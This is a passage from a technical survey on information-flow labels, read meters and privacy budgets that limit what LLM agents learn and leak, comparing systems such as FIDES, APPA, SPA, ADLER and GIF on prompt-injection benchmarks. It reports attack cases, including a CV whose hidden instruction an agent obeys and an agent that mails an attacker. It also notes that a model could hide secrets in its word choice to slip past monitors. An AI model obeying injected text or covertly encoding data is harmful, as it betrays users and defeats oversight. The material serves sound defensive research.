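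Their version of probabilistic noninterference allows one exception, for differences that arise because some runs never finish. The team bounds that exception. If μ and ν give the probabilities of each visible outcome q under two different secrets, and the runs fail to finish with probabilities a and b, then

½ Σ |μ(q) − ν(q)| ≤ (a + b)/2.

If each run fails to finish 2% of the time, the two sets of probabilities can differ by at most 0.02 on this measure.

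This guarantee also applies when the agent is the observer, because the conversation itself has a label. If the conversation is still labeled public at the end of a run, its text could not have depended on the payroll table, apart from the small leak through unfinished runs. This is about the best evidence an operator could have that a model learned nothing about payroll from its tools. The guarantee requires every data source to be labeled correctly, and the theorem treats all data sources as part of the program.

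This strength has several drawbacks. LLMbda stops some runs that a looser system would allow. In one example, a program tells the model that x is false and then, only if a secret is true, tells it to set x to true. The conversation would become secret if the secret is true and stay public if it is false, which is Fenton's leak again. LLMbda therefore halts the program before it sends the second message.

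An agent normally retries when its code fails, but the error message may depend on untrusted data, in which case every later attempt would inherit the message's label. Randori, the agent that Garby and colleagues wrote in LLMbda, avoids this by testing its code on artificial data until the code works, and only then running it on the real data.

Other tasks are impossible without an exception. If a user asks the agent to find a friend's bank details on the friend's website and send 50 dollars, untrusted data has to decide where the money goes. Randori's plans may therefore endorse data as trusted. The team ran each of AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks three times, and Randori completed 36 of the 48 runs with GPT-5.2. The team also tested CaMeL with that model, and it completed 32 runs with policy checks off and 18 with them on. Without endorsement, the number of runs Randori completed fell from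 36 to 30 with one of the other models and from 31 to 26 with another. The margins of error are about 20 percentage points either way, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

The attacker succeeded in two of 1,296 attacked runs. In both, the user had told the agent to make whatever payment a file specified, and the attacker had replaced the file. Labels can't detect this kind of attack once the agent has endorsed the file. The other 1,294 runs are less impressive than they sound, because in 97 of the 144 pairings of task and attack, the attack needs a tool that the agent's plan would never contain. Any agent that fixes its plan before reading untrusted data would resist most of those attacks.

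### Why a model's output takes every label in its context

In an ordinary program, a checker can see that a line uses only the price and the quantity. A language model computes the chance of each next word from the whole context, and nobody can tell from that calculation which passages mattered. A payroll row might make the assistant's order to a supplier slightly more generous. A model could also encode a secret in its choice of words, for example by opening a letter with "Dear" instead of "Hello". The safe rule is to assume that everything in the context affected the output, so the output takes the join of all the labels. If the context holds payroll data and a web page, even a one-word reply is labeled secret and untrusted.

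The developer could ask the model which passages it used, but then the label would depend on the model's honesty and accuracy. In *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) object more generally that security engineers try to rest a guarantee on a few predictable components, and a language model is neither predictable nor easy to inspect. An attacker can exploit the 1% of cases that a 99% accurate monitor gets wrong.

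Costa and colleagues mention a more careful alternative by Siddiqui and others. It looks for the messages that influenced a response, then regenerates the response from those messages alone, so the new response can have a lower label. This blocks direct copying from the omitted messages. But the choice of which messages to omit depends on the full context, so it could still reveal something about them.

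The safe rule therefore leads to label creep. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) proves two consequences for labels made up of a list of permitted readers and a trust level. A label can tighten only a limited number of times, at most 51 if there are 50 possible readers and two trust levels. Once a label is too strict for some action, the agent cannot make that action possible again by reading more.

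### Three ways to keep an agent working

APPA keeps the strict labels but adds ways to recover from a block. When a policy check fails, the system lists what would make the call possible. The agent may have to complete an earlier step first. An authority, either a person or a fixed rule, can approve that exact call once. Approved software can clean the data, for instance by removing names. Or the agent can do the risky reading in a child branch, a temporary copy of the conversation that starts with the parent's label.

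Suppose the assistant needs a delivery date from a supplier's website. The child branch reads the site, and the child's label becomes untrusted. It returns a date in a format that the parent set beforehand, and APPA discards the rest of the child's conversation, so the parent never sees the web page. If the operator has decided that dates in this format may count as trusted, the parent's label doesn't change and the assistant can still place orders. The date may still be false, because a compromised child can return any value that fits the format.

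APPA also computes the label that a call would produce before allowing it. This matters for tools that read and send in one step. One tool in the team's tests reads a confidential ledger and emails it to an outsider, and checking only the label from before the call would not reveal a problem.

Kravchenko and colleagues ran APPA with three models on two benchmarks. On AgentThreatBench, which tests known weaknesses of agents, it completed 64.2% to 76.7% of tasks. On Bench-Corp, a set of 20 multi-step office scenarios, it completed 87% to 91%, compared with 90% to 92.5% for versions without enforcement. No attack succeeded in 1,320 protected runs, while 30% to 39.5% succeeded against the unprotected versions on Bench-Corp. Much of the completed work depended on the recovery routes. With GPT-5.6 Luna, completion on Bench-Corp fell from 88% to 56.5% without child branches and to 35% without the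 suggested remedies.

The team also tested two configurations of Microsoft's version of FIDES on Bench-Corp. The configurations completed 36% to 46% of tasks and let through 26% to 35% of attacks. The comparison is lopsided because the policies the team wrote for FIDES left out the rules on exact recipients, the order of steps and outside approval, which many of the scenarios test.

*SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) avoids the rising context label by never showing the planner tool results. For each request, the planner writes a complete plan in a small language before any tool runs. A checker then follows the labels through the plan, including both sides of every branch, much as a type system would. If any step breaks a policy, SPA rejects the whole plan and doesn't send it back for revision. This prevents leaks through refusal messages, which remain possible in FIDES because it tells the planner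 when it has blocked a call.

SPA also keeps its labels from one request to the next. If the assistant fetches an invoice on Monday and has to pay it on Tuesday, the planner sees on Tuesday that an invoice exists, what fields it has and why Monday's plan fetched it, but not the amount or the account number. The plan can refer to the invoice, but SPA loads the contents, with Monday's label, only when the plan runs.

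Girrens and Wang tested this on AgentDojo and on a version in which they split each task into several requests. Without label checks, attacks succeeded in only 0.4% of runs on the original and 0.3% on the split version, so fixing the plan in advance had already blocked nearly all attacks. Adding the checks lowered these rates to 0% and 0.2%. The checks reduced task completion much more, from 53% to 29% on the original and from 62.5% to 35.3% on the split version, mainly because SPA rejected plans that used untrusted results in consequential actions. Girrens and Wang acknowledge that the attack was a poor test of whether data from one day could cause harm on a later day.

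*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) introduces Prudentia, an agent built on FIDES. Prudentia tells its planner about the labels and policies so that it can plan around them. Before the planner opens a variable, it is supposed to explain why it must and which tools it will need afterwards. It can also ask the user to endorse the contents. If an email lists ten jobs, one endorsement lets the agent do all ten, whereas an agent that opened the email without endorsement would need ten separate approvals.

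The team counted how many approvals each agent would need for the AgentDojo tasks it completed. With OpenAI's o4-mini, Prudentia needed 19.2 on average over five runs of the benchmark and FIDES needed 36.8, while they completed similar shares of the tasks (73.2% and 75.7%). With o3-mini, Prudentia completed 59.1% of tasks without any approval, against 50.1% for FIDES and 24.3% for a basic agent that had to ask before every consequential action. No people took part, and the team assumed that a user would approve every request in a task that ended well, so the counts measure interruptions but not whether users would notice a bad request.

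### The context label as an inventory of holdings

Ordinary software maintains the context label, so the model can't lower it by generating a persuasive argument. If each data source has its own label, a context label that doesn't include payroll shows that nothing labelled payroll has entered the context, which a list of the agent's permissions can't show.

How well a label works as an inventory of what an agent has read depends on the kind of label. In an example from Microsoft, an agent that works for Alex reads one email that only Alex and Priya may see and another that only Alex and Marco may see. Only Alex is on both lists, so the combined label is {Alex}, which correctly stops the agent from sending Marco a reply based on both emails. The label is nearly useless as an inventory, though, because a single private note of Alex's would have produced the same label. Labels that accumulate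 the names of sources, such as {payroll, bids}, keep the information an inventory needs.

Some ways of keeping an agent working make its context label less accurate. When a user of Prudentia endorses an email, its contents enter the context as trusted, and the label no longer shows that outside text is there. One-time approval in APPA avoids this because it lets a call through without changing any label. The context label also omits data in variables, files and memory, which are part of an agent's holdings if the agent can open them later. SPA stores a label with each saved result, so an operator could add those results to the inventory.

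A more basic problem is that these systems were designed to govern actions. Costa and colleagues and Kolluri and colleagues assume that the planner is trustworthy and that the danger comes from outside data. The planner can inspect any variable at any time and loses only some later actions. Prudentia opens all the variables once the planner opens one without endorsement, on the grounds that hiding the rest would no longer avoid any approvals. Kravchenko and colleagues treat the model as untrusted, but APPA still lets it read restricted data if it accepts a stricter label. An agent that wants to know the bids but doesn't need to act on them in the same run therefore loses nothing by reading them.

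An operator could use the label to limit what the model learns by checking it before each query to the model. Costa and colleagues note that FIDES can apply a policy to every step the planner takes, including these queries, and not only to tool calls. A rule that no query may contain payroll data would keep the table out of the model's context, though the FIDES tests didn't include such a rule.

The closest evidence on how restricting what a planner can read would affect task completion comes from SPA. Girrens and Wang switched off the label checks and compared planners that could read saved results with planners that saw only descriptions of them. Planners that could read the results completed 65.9% of the split tasks, compared with 62.5% for the others. In banking, reading the results raised completion from 56.2% to 81.3%, but in travel, which had only 20 tasks, completion fell from 70%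 to 50%.

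## Counting the bits that reach an agent

A context label can show which kinds of information the purchasing assistant has read, but not how much of each. An operator who wants to limit how much the assistant learns therefore also needs a number. The easiest one to get is the maximum amount of information each answer can carry, which follows from restricting the replies a tool may give.

### Answers from a fixed list

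Suppose a tool may give only one of N replies, and the operator wrote the list before the tool read any data. Call the secret S and the reply Y. Mutual information is the same in both directions, so it also equals the uncertainty about the reply minus what would remain for somebody who knew the secret:

I(S;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|S) ≤ H(Y) ≤ log₂ N.

The first inequality holds because the remaining uncertainty, H(Y|S), can't be negative. The second holds because entropy is greatest, at log₂ N, when all N replies are equally likely. A yes-or-no answer therefore carries at most 1 bit, a choice among 8 options at most 3, and a choice among 1,000 options at most about 9.97.

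This bound doesn't depend on the size of the secret. A tool could search the payroll table, the mailbox and every bid before it replies "yes" or "no", and the assistant would still gain at most 1 bit about all of them combined. The bound holds even if an attacker controls the tool, as long as the tool can't reply in any other way. Many replies carry less than the maximum. For example, the answer about Ana's top four bands carries about 0.81 bits on average.

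The list of options must not depend on the secret. If a tool offers two options and one reads "accept the bid of $912,000", the assistant learns the bid from the wording, whichever option the tool picks.

Costa and colleagues build this idea into the labels of FIDES. When the planner sends a variable to the quarantined model, it can specify the form of the answer: true or false, one item from a list, or free text. A technique called constrained decoding then prevents the quarantined model from writing anything that doesn't fit the form. FIDES adds the form to the answer's label and orders the forms by how much information they can carry:

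bool ⊑ enum ⊑ string.

Here bool means true or false, enum means one item from a list, and string means free text, which has no fixed limit on the number of bits it can carry. A policy can use the extra part of the label to make exceptions. For example, it could let a true-or-false answer from an untrusted web page influence a payment, because the page can affect the decision by at most 1 bit, but still refuse free text from the same page.

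Joining these labels doesn't add their bits together, however. The join of two true-or-false labels, or of twenty, is still true-or-false. FIDES can use the labels to limit the width of each answer, but they don't show how many answers the planner has collected.

*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) applies the same bound to an agent that sorts bug reports. L3M is Amazon's software for running agents, written in Lean, a language that also lets programmers prove theorems about their programs. Anyone can write a bug report, so the agent never reads one directly. A short program fetches the report and gives it to a fresh agent that has no files, no network access and no other permissions. The program asks whether the report describes a regression in the parser, and converts the reply into "yes", "no" or "unclear".

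An attacker's text may take over the fresh agent, but it can change only which of the three words reaches the main agent. Each call therefore gives the report at most log₂ 3 (about 1.58) bits of influence. The program also converts crashes, timeouts and unexpected replies into "unclear", since a visible crash would act as a fourth reply. The bound assumes that the call's duration reveals nothing more. It doesn't guarantee a correct answer, and it is useless if the main agent also opens the report.

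Fixing the length of free text also limits how much information it can carry. In another L3M example, one agent reads a company's private files and has no network access, while a second agent searches the web and has no access to the files. The first agent sends the second a question padded to exactly k bytes. The second agent can learn about the files only through that question, so it learns at most 8k bits about them. With a 40-byte question about the sealed bids, the searching agent would learn at most 320 bits about them, however many searches it runs. Without the padding, the question's length would also carry information.

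### How small answers add up

The limits on how many bits each answer can carry add up over successive answers. Four yes-or-no answers carry up to 4 bits, enough to identify Ana's pay band out of 16. The assistant asks whether her band is in the top eight, then whether it is in the top half of the remaining eight, and two more such questions leave one band. Four thousand such answers would give the assistant the whole payroll table.

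Twenty yes-or-no answers can single out one item among 2²⁰, or 1,048,576. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, compare this to the game Twenty Questions, in which one player identifies an object the other has in mind. The questioner does well by choosing each question based on the earlier answers, as an agent does when it queries a tool.

A rule that every answer must be short therefore protects very little unless somebody also keeps a running total. A thousand calls to a tool that answers with one of three words could bring in 1,585 bits. The scope of the total also matters. If the limit is 20 bits for the whole payroll table, which holds 4,000 bits, the assistant could use all 20 on five people and learn their exact pay bands.

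### A meter that counts what an agent reads

Eisenach and colleagues describe a design for such a running total in an appendix to *L3M* (30 September 2026), but they have not yet implemented it. The current version of L3M limits how many model calls, bytes and wake-ups an agent may use, but it doesn't distinguish payroll data from other data.

The design's lowest label is "Public" and its highest is "NonPublic". An operator can define labels between them for particular kinds of information, such as payroll. Data that mixes two different kinds is labeled NonPublic. For each label K, the software keeps a total called ingress[K], which counts the bytes with that label that have entered the agent, including those from files, web pages, tool results and messages from other agents.

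This total only grows. A separate check compares it with a limit to determine whether the agent may continue. The count of what the assistant has read stays correct even if the operator raises the payroll limit from 500 bytes to 5,000 on Wednesday, or sets no limit at all.

When data comes from a source that no labelling rule covers, the meter counts those bytes under NonPublic, whereas Microsoft's version of FIDES treats an unlabelled tool as trusted and public. The software that passes tool results to the agent does the counting, so it covers a new tool as soon as a developer registers it. The only text left uncounted is what the trusted software itself supplies, such as the system prompt, the list of tools and the time.

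#### Why the charge falls at the read

Once a model has worked on a text, nobody can tell which words of its output came from the payroll table. The read is the last point at which the software can assign bytes to a label. Charging there is also sufficient, because the agent's output can depend on the secret only through the agent's state, meaning everything it has taken in. The data-processing inequality then gives

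I(secret; output) ≤ I(secret; state) ≤ 8 × ingress[K] bits.

Eisenach and colleagues are mainly interested in the first term because they want to limit leaks. An operator who wants to limit what the agent itself learns can use the second. The bound also works for the masked payroll table because the meter counts the table's size, not what the table reveals on its own. The total counted for payroll is therefore already high enough when the random numbers arrive.

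For leaks, the design adds a second total, egress[K], which counts the bytes the agent sends after it has read anything labelled K. Every outgoing byte counts in full towards every label the agent holds, because the agent could hide a secret in any of them. The leak can't exceed either total, so

leak(K) ≤ min(ingress[K], egress[K]).

If an agent reads 64 bytes of NonPublic data and then sends two 50-byte messages, it can leak at most 64 bytes, the smaller of the total read and the total sent. The software has to take this minimum once, over the totals, because taking it separately for each message would give 50 + 50 = 100 bytes, which is more than the agent read.

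The smaller number can understate what the agent itself knows. If the assistant reads the whole payroll file and then sends a 10-byte order, it has leaked at most 10 bytes, but it may know everybody's pay. Only the intake total limits how much the agent can learn.

#### Files and other agents

An agent can also save what it has read in a file that it or another agent opens later. The design gives the file a stamp that records how much information of each kind it may contain. The software ties the stamp to a content hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file's bytes, and recomputes the hash whenever an agent opens the file. If the hash matches, the software adds the stamped amounts to the reader's count. If it doesn't, the software adds the file's full size at the NonPublic label, so nobody can change the contents and use the old stamp to understate what the file contains. Rereading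 its own notes adds nothing to an agent's count, because the notes can contain only information that has already been counted.

Messages between agents carry charges too, and the receiver takes on the sender's labels. Otherwise the assistant could get round its limit by asking ten helpers to read 100 payroll rows each and report back. When a helper C returns a report R to its parent P, the parent's charge is

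min(size of R, ingress_C[K] − the part that came from P).

Say the assistant gives a helper 200 bytes of payroll data, the helper reads another 500 bytes, and it returns a 1,000-byte report. This adds 500 bytes to the assistant's count. The assistant already held the first 200 bytes, so the report can't contain more new payroll data than the 500 bytes the helper read.

### Why byte counts are too high

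Suppose the payroll file is 20,000 bytes long and has a 20-byte line for each employee, giving their name, staff number and pay band. A meter that counts bytes records 160,000 bits for the file. The pay bands hold only 4,000 bits, so for an assistant that already has the staff list, that figure is 40 times too high.

This error makes it hard to choose a limit. With a payroll limit of 4,000 bits, the assistant could read 25 lines of the file, which contain 100 bits of information about pay. If a tool returned each pay band as a 4-bit code in a fixed order, the same limit would let the assistant learn the pay bands of all 1,000 employees. The effect of a limit in bytes therefore depends heavily on how the data is formatted.

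Compression reduces the error. A lossless code, which lets a reader recover the exact original, can't on average be shorter than the entropy of the messages it encodes. The meter can therefore count the compressed size and still have an upper bound, at least on average over many messages. The operator has to fix the compression method in advance, without using the secret, because a compressor that already contained the payroll table would reduce the file to almost nothing.

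The best compression methods rely on prediction. In arithmetic coding, a word to which the predictor gave probability p takes about −log₂ p bits, so expected words take fewer bits than surprising ones. Rinberg and colleagues report that gzip reduces most text to about 0.33 of its size, while arithmetic coding with a language model's predictions reaches about 0.1 on text like Wikipedia. The table applies those ratios to the payroll file, though a real payroll file might compress better or worse than ordinary prose.

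| What the meter charges for | Bits |
|---|---|
| Raw bytes | 160,000 |
| File compressed with gzip, at 0.33 | about 53,000 |
| File compressed with a language model, at 0.1 | about 16,000 |
| Pay bands only, for a reader who knows the rest | 4,000 |

The last row follows a suggestion by Eisenach and colleagues that the meter should count only what the receiver could not have reconstructed itself, which they call the residual. An assistant that already has the staff list can fill in the names and numbers, so the meter would count only the bands.

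Rinberg and colleagues tested how small a residual can be, using two models from Anthropic's Claude 4.5 family, the small Haiku and the large Opus. Haiku attempted a problem and wrote ten yes-or-no questions about its own attempt. Opus answered them, and Haiku revised its solution. Only the ten answers had to travel between the models, because anyone with a copy of Haiku could regenerate the questions. Full Opus solutions to school maths problems averaged 195 tokens (words or pieces of words), or roughly 3,200 bits.

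With ten bits of help from Opus, Haiku solved 23% to 72% of the problems it had first got wrong on five easier sets, and 7% to 38% on three harder ones. The 72% comes from a set of only 12 problems. Haiku made most of this gain without Opus. In a control run where it answered its own questions and received nothing from Opus, it solved 19% to 67% on the easier sets and 6.5% to 36% on the harder ones, and it did better than with Opus's help on two of the eight sets.

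The control run shows how hard it would be to count only the residual against the allowance. Haiku's first attempts failed, so a meter based on those attempts would have counted Opus's help on problems that Haiku could solve by thinking longer. A meter based on too high an estimate of Haiku's ability would have counted too little. Undercounting is the dangerous error because the total would no longer be an upper limit. A byte count can't undercount, though it wastes much of the allowance.

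### Charging only for what the private data changed

*Answer-Only Disclosure* (Yuan, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes ADLER, a system that already counts something close to the residual against a budget. ADLER limits what the cloud model, a large AI model on a remote server, learns from a private document. The document stays on the user's device with a small model, the client. The cloud model sees only a public view the user has approved, such as the question without the document.

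The two models write the answer together. The cloud model proposes up to eight tokens at a time and sends its 64 most likely candidates for each position, with their probabilities. The client, which has read the document, picks every token. When its choice differs from the proposal, or the proposed tokens run out, it sends the answer so far and the cloud model continues from there. The content of the client's messages therefore reveals nothing beyond the public view and the answer, even if the cloud model misbehaves.

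The answer can still reveal the document, which is why the client keeps a ledger. Let p be the public reference, the probabilities the client would use for the next token if it ignored the document. The client shifts them towards tokens that the document supports:

μ(x) ∝ p(x) e^{λs(x)}, with λ between 0 and 1.

The score s(x) measures how strongly the small model's reading of the document favours token x, and λ sets how far the client follows it. The charge for the token is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far μ has moved from p:

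D(μ‖p) = Σ μ(x) ln(μ(x)/p(x)).

This is measured in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. If p gives "yes" and "no" equal chances and the document moves them to 90% and 10%, the token uses 0.37 nats, or 0.53 bits, of the budget. If the document changes nothing, the token uses none. For each token, the client picks the largest λ that keeps the amount used within the remaining budget β, then subtracts that amount from β. Once the budget is used up, λ is 0 and the client finishes the answer from the public reference.

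The ledger gives a much lower count than the log₂ N bound. Each token is one of 151,665 possibilities, so the bound is about 17 bits per token, or about 5,000 bits for a typical maths answer of 290 tokens. The ledger's average for such answers was 72 nats, or 104 bits.

#### What the theorem guarantees

Let T be everything the cloud model receives. Yuan and colleagues prove that for every document and every strategy of the cloud model, the distribution of T diverges by at most β from its distribution under the public reference. The proof adds up the charges token by token, since the ledger never lets the sum exceed β. Three limits follow:

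- The mutual information between the document and T, given the public view, is at most β.
- For any two documents with the same public view, the chance of any particular observation differs by at most √(2β).
- If a secret is equally likely to take any of m values, the chance r that the cloud model guesses it satisfies r ln(rm) + (1 − r) ln((1 − r)/(1 − 1/m)) ≤ β.

The second limit rules nothing out for any budget the team tested, because √(2β) reaches 1 when β is half a nat, and no two probabilities can differ by more than 1. The third is more useful. A random six-digit code has a million possible values and carries 13.8 nats. With a budget of 4 nats, the chance of guessing it is at most 0.34. With 16 nats, the budget exceeds the information in the code, so the bound rules nothing out.

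The chance can be as high as 0.34 at 4 nats because the theorem limits only the average amount revealed. A client could name the code outright in a third of its answers, reveal nothing in the rest, and stay within that limit. If every answer narrowed the possibilities equally, 4 nats would raise the chance of a correct guess from one in a million to about 55 in a million. To hold the chance to one in a thousand, the budget would have to be 0.006 nats. Budgets also add across answers, so ten answers about the same document at 4 nats each have a combined limit of 40 nats.

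#### The planted-secret test

Yuan and colleagues hid a random six-digit account code in each of 96 documents. For half of the documents, the user asked for the code. They compared ADLER with speculative decoding, a common method in which the small model drafts several tokens and sends them to the cloud model for approval. With speculative decoding, the code never appeared in an answer, but in 5 of the 48 sessions where the user asked for it, all six digits leaked to the cloud model in drafts that it then rejected.

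With ADLER, the code never reached the cloud model except as part of an answer. Without a budget, it appeared in 46 of the 48 answers to requests for it. With a budget of 4 or 16 nats, it appeared in none. The theorem gives no protection at 16 nats, so that result is only an observation about 48 answers. The budgets also kept the code from users who asked for it.

#### What a budget costs in accuracy

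The team then measured accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, with every number hidden from the cloud model. The client models had 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters, and the cloud model had 7 billion, which is small for a cloud model. The table gives the share of 300 problems solved, with answers accepted in several formats.

| Arrangement | 0.5B client | 1.5B client | Average charge |
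|---|---|---|---|
| Small model alone | 0.41 | 0.67 | Nothing sent |
| Cloud model alone, numbers hidden | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0 |
| ADLER, 16-nat budget | 0.02 | 0.04 | 16 nats |
| ADLER, no budget | 0.83 | 0.85 | 72 and 52 nats |
| Cloud model writes a program, client runs it | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Cloud model sees the whole problem | 0.92 | 0.92 | Everything sent |

Without a cap, ADLER doubles the small client's accuracy. With a cap of 16 nats, it does far worse than the small model alone, because the budget runs out early and the client completes the solution from a reference with placeholders instead of numbers. In a separate run with the 0.5B client, accuracy was 0.07 with a 32-nat budget, 0.53 with a 64-nat budget and 0.81 with no budget. So the budgets that could protect a six-digit code are far too small for these problems.

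Most of the charge also went to tokens other than numerals. Numerals made up 16% of the tokens in the small client's answers and 30% of the charge. The ledger limits how much the answer depends on the document, and a document can change the wording of a solution without revealing anything the user cares about.

The program in the fifth row needs no privacy budget. The cloud model writes a short function from the masked problem, and the client runs it on the real numbers and sends nothing back. This solves 69% of the problems and discloses nothing beyond the public view, so for arithmetic like this, most users should probably try it before using 50 nats or more per answer.

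A budget lowers the score less when the task is to give short answers about documents. On questions from the MuSiQue question set, with the cloud model seeing only the question, the small client scored 0.157 with a 16-nat budget and 0.158 without one. However, the small model alone scored 0.150, so the cloud model added little even without a budget.

### Graded labels

ADLER can compute its charges because the client holds both sets of probabilities, with the document and without it. An ordinary agent mixes everything it has read in one context, so the safe rule is to give each output every label in that context. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) proposes replacing these all-or-nothing labels with graded ones, which would show how much information an output carries about each labelled input. For example, an order for chairs might be labelled "payroll 0.1 bits, bids 12 bits" instead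 of {payroll, bids}, and a policy could ignore the payroll part.

One way to estimate those numbers, described in the same work, is to remove or alter an input and measure how the probabilities of the agent's actions change. For the purchasing assistant, a developer would run the model again with different payroll data and compare the orders it writes. Another way is to trace the input's effect inside the model. Both methods require the developer to decide first which stretches of text share a label, because the context is one long stream of tokens, and token boundaries don't show where one source ends and another begins.

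*GIF* (Štorek, Holzer and colleagues, 2026) presents a version that gives results in bits. In its example, an agent screening job applicants reads a CV with a hidden instruction to recommend the candidate at a salary of $200,000, and the agent obeys. GIF attributes 82 bits of influence on the recommendation to the hidden instruction, 27 bits to the employer's hiring criteria and 16 bits to the rest of the text.

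GIF works on embeddings, the lists of numbers that a model uses to represent tokens. It considers what would happen if small random noise were added to the embeddings of one passage, and estimates how much the next token would reveal about the noise. If the output hardly shifts, the passage has little influence. The score is

½ Σ log(1 + τλᵢ),

where τ is the size of the noise and each λᵢ measures how strongly the output reacts to noise in one direction. Štorek and colleagues prove, with a computer-checked proof in Lean, that the score is at least as large as the true information flow from the noise, apart from an error that becomes negligible as the noise shrinks.

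Unlike the bits on a read meter, these bits measure information about artificial noise. For small noise, the score is roughly proportional to τ, so halving the noise roughly halves the score. The proof also covers only small changes, and replacing one pay band with another is a large jump between embeddings. An operator therefore couldn't subtract GIF's 82 bits from a 4,000-bit payroll allowance.

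The calculation needs access to the model's internal workings, which companies rarely give to outsiders, but a small substitute model can stand in for the real one. When Štorek and colleagues used a 0.6-billion-parameter model to analyse the behaviour of one 200 times larger, a standard measure of attack detection changed by at most 0.7 percentage points. Exact scores also take too much computation for whole runs, so GIF estimates them from random samples. In a test on 150 output tokens, the estimates put the input tokens in nearly the right order (a rank correlation of 0.99), but the estimated values were still off by about 36% with the largest samples. The team therefore uses the scores to rank passages and passes the top few to another language model, which decides whether to allow the action.

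GIF is useful as a ranking. In one test, an agent sent an email to an attacker's address but with the wrong contents, so the benchmark counted the attack as a failure. GIF traced 31% of the information in the address to the attacker's text. The team also tested the rankings more widely by checking how often the highest-ranked tokens came from text that the benchmarks had marked as malicious or private. This measure scored 0.91 and 0.92 at separating runs with a violation from runs without one on two sets of prompt-injection attacks, but only 0.75 on a set of privacy leaks, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

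An accurate graded label would still describe only the output, not what the agent knows. If the assistant reads the whole payroll table and then orders chairs without using it, the order should get a payroll score near zero, but the assistant still has all 4,000 bits and can use them in its next decision.

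## How a differential privacy budget limits learning about individuals

Under a 20-bit limit on the payroll table, the purchasing assistant could still learn five people's exact pay bands. Differential privacy rules this out by adding noise that limits how much one person's record can shift the probability of each possible answer. The parameter ε (epsilon) sets that limit.

### The definition

Call two payroll tables neighbours if they differ only in one employee's pay band. Let M be the tool that answers the assistant, noise included. M is ε-differentially private if, for all neighbours D and D′ and every set S of possible answers,

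Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

The rule also holds with D and D′ swapped, so changing Ana's band can raise or lower the chance of any answer by a factor of at most e^ε. That factor is about 1.105 at ε = 0.1, 2.7 at ε = 1 and 22,000 at ε = 10. At ε = 0 it is exactly 1, so no single change affects the chance of any answer. Because a series of single changes can turn any payroll table into any other, the definition then becomes probabilistic noninterference.

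The guarantee also applies to the consequences of an answer. *Distance Makes the Types Grow Stronger* (Reed and Pierce, 2010) gives the example of a patient who worries that a hospital query will lead an insurer to refuse to insure them. If the chance of refusal is 5% without the patient's record in the data, then at ε = 0.1 it is at most about 5.5% with the record included.

A looser form, (ε, δ)-differential privacy, adds a small number δ to the right-hand side:

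Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

*Privacy Odometers and Filters* (Rogers, Roth and colleagues, 2016) describes δ as the probability that privacy loss is much worse than ε. A tool that published each employee's record with probability δ, and otherwise nothing, would satisfy this definition even with ε = 0. With 1,000 employees and δ = 0.001, it would expose one person on average, so δ must be far smaller than one divided by the number of people. The form without δ is called pure differential privacy.

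Under some definitions, neighbours differ by having one record added or removed instead of changed. Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues prove in *Differential Privacy versus Quantitative Information Flow* (2010) that changing a person's value can then shift the odds by a factor of e^(2ε), because the change counts as one removal and one addition. Two tools labelled ε = 1 may therefore protect Ana's pay band to different degrees.

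### One noisy count

Suppose the assistant asks how many employees are in the top four pay bands, and the true answer is 250. The sensitivity of a query is the most that one record can change its exact answer, which is 1 for a count. The Laplace mechanism adds a random number z to the exact answer, with probability density

(1/2b) e^(−|z|/b), where b = sensitivity/ε.

At ε = 0.1, b is 10. The noise averages zero and falls between −30 and 30 about 95% of the time. The tool might report 258, for example.

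If Ana is in the top four bands, moving her to a lower one would reduce the exact count from 250 to 249. The report of 258 is 8 away from 250 and 9 away from 249, so it is e^(−0.8)/e^(−0.9) = e^0.1 times as likely when the exact count is 250 as when it is 249. No report can give a larger ratio, because any report's distances from 249 and 250 differ by at most 1.

An error of 30 is tolerable in a count of 250 people, but it makes the answer to "How many people called Ana are in the top four bands?" useless. The assistant can't get round this by scaling up the answer. Reed and Pierce consider a query that returns 1,000 if one named person has some property and 0 otherwise. Its sensitivity is 1,000, so the tool has to add 1,000 times as much noise as it would to a count.

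Noise also protects Ana against pairs of harmless-looking questions. *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* (Dwork and Roth, 2014) describes a differencing attack, which here would compare the number of employees in the top four bands with the number in those bands not named Ana. Exact answers would reveal whether Ana is in those bands. With noise at ε = 0.1 on each answer, the difference has a standard deviation of 20, which hides whether the true difference is 0 or 1.

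### What the assistant can conclude about one person

A limit on the probability of answers is also a limit on beliefs. Let a and b be two possible pay bands for Ana, and y the answer that the assistant receives. Bayes' rule gives

Pr[a | y] / Pr[b | y] = (Pr[a] / Pr[b]) × (Pr[y | a] / Pr[y | b]).

The left side gives the odds after the answer, and the first factor on the right gives the odds before it. If the assistant already knows everyone else's band, a and b correspond to two neighbouring tables, so the last factor lies between e^(−ε) and e^ε. The answer can therefore multiply or divide the odds by at most e^ε.

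With 16 equally likely bands, the odds that Ana is in any particular one are 1 to 15. An answer at ε = 1 can raise them to at most 2.72 to 15, a probability of 15.3%. If the assistant was already 50% sure of her band from other evidence, the same answer could raise that to 73%. The budget limits the change in belief, so an agent that starts with good information may end up nearly certain.

The definition of differential privacy uses an observer who knows every record but one, because that leaves only one record to discover. Ünsal and Önen (2022), in *Information-Theoretic Approaches to Differential Privacy*, call this observer the informed adversary. The bound also holds for an assistant that knows nobody's band, if Ana's band is independent of the others. It can fail when records are correlated. If Ana belongs to a team of five who are always in the same band, changing her band means changing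 five records. Dwork and Naor (2010), in *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases*, give the factor for a group of c people as e^(cε), so at ε = 1 the assistant's confidence in its guess about Ana could reach 91% instead of 15.3%.

An agent's intelligence doesn't weaken the guarantee. Rogers and colleagues state the post-processing theorem, the counterpart of the data-processing inequality, under which anything computed from a differentially private answer is private with the same ε and δ.

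### How the costs add up

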